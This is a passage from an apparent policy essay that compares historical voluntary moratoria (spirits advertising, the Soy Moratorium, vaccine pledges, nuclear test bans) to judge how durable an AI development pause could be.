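| EU's 30% offer | The EU | Comparable efforts by others | Published emissions, but no agreed comparison | None | Open from 2007 to 2020, never in force | The EU never judged the condition met |
| Spirits advertising | Members of the trade association | None stated | Anyone with a radio or television | None formal, but a risk of legislation | 60 years on radio, 48 on television | Seagram defected and the rest followed |
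| Soy | The main traders | Forest cleared after July 2008 | Satellites and audits | Farmers lost buyers, and traders risked losing customers | Almost 20 years | A state withdrew tax benefits |
| Vaccines | 9 companies | Safety and efficacy shown in Phase 3 | FDA review | Rejection by the FDA | About 10 weeks for Pfizer | Pfizer, then others, met the condition |

The spirits ban and the Soy Moratorium lasted longest. In both, outsiders could detect a breach without the companies' cooperation, and members could keep making money while complying. The gene-splicing halt and the vaccine pledge were much shorter, and everyone involved could see how they would end. Each also had the backing of a powerful institution, as the NIH paid for much of the gene-splicing research and the FDA decided whether a vaccine could be sold.

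The two long-lived agreements ended because outside pressures made compliance more expensive. Brewers and winemakers had never joined the spirits ban, and a state government decided to punish the soy traders for their restraint. Good monitoring did not save either agreement. Everyone could see Seagram's commercials, and the satellites still worked when the traders left. An AI pause that cost developers little in its first year could fail the same way by its third, for example if a government offered large contracts to whichever developer resumed first.

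Most of these parties could also have tolerated coming second. A biologist who waited seven months could still publish, and Moderna sold hundreds of millions of doses despite applying after Pfizer. Seagram gained only a few months of advertising before its rivals were free to copy it. A soy trader that cheated might have won some suppliers, but not the whole market. The EU's offer concerned a shared burden, with no reward for finishing first.

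The nuclear powers had more reason to fear a permanent disadvantage. But by 1958 each side could already do the other terrible damage, and a new series of tests would improve their weapons without deciding the contest. The United States was behind in atmospheric testing for several months in 1961 and 1962 and recovered. A developer that expects AI to improve itself may believe it could never close a gap of that length, which would make even a well-monitored moratorium harder to accept than it was for Eisenhower or Khrushchev.
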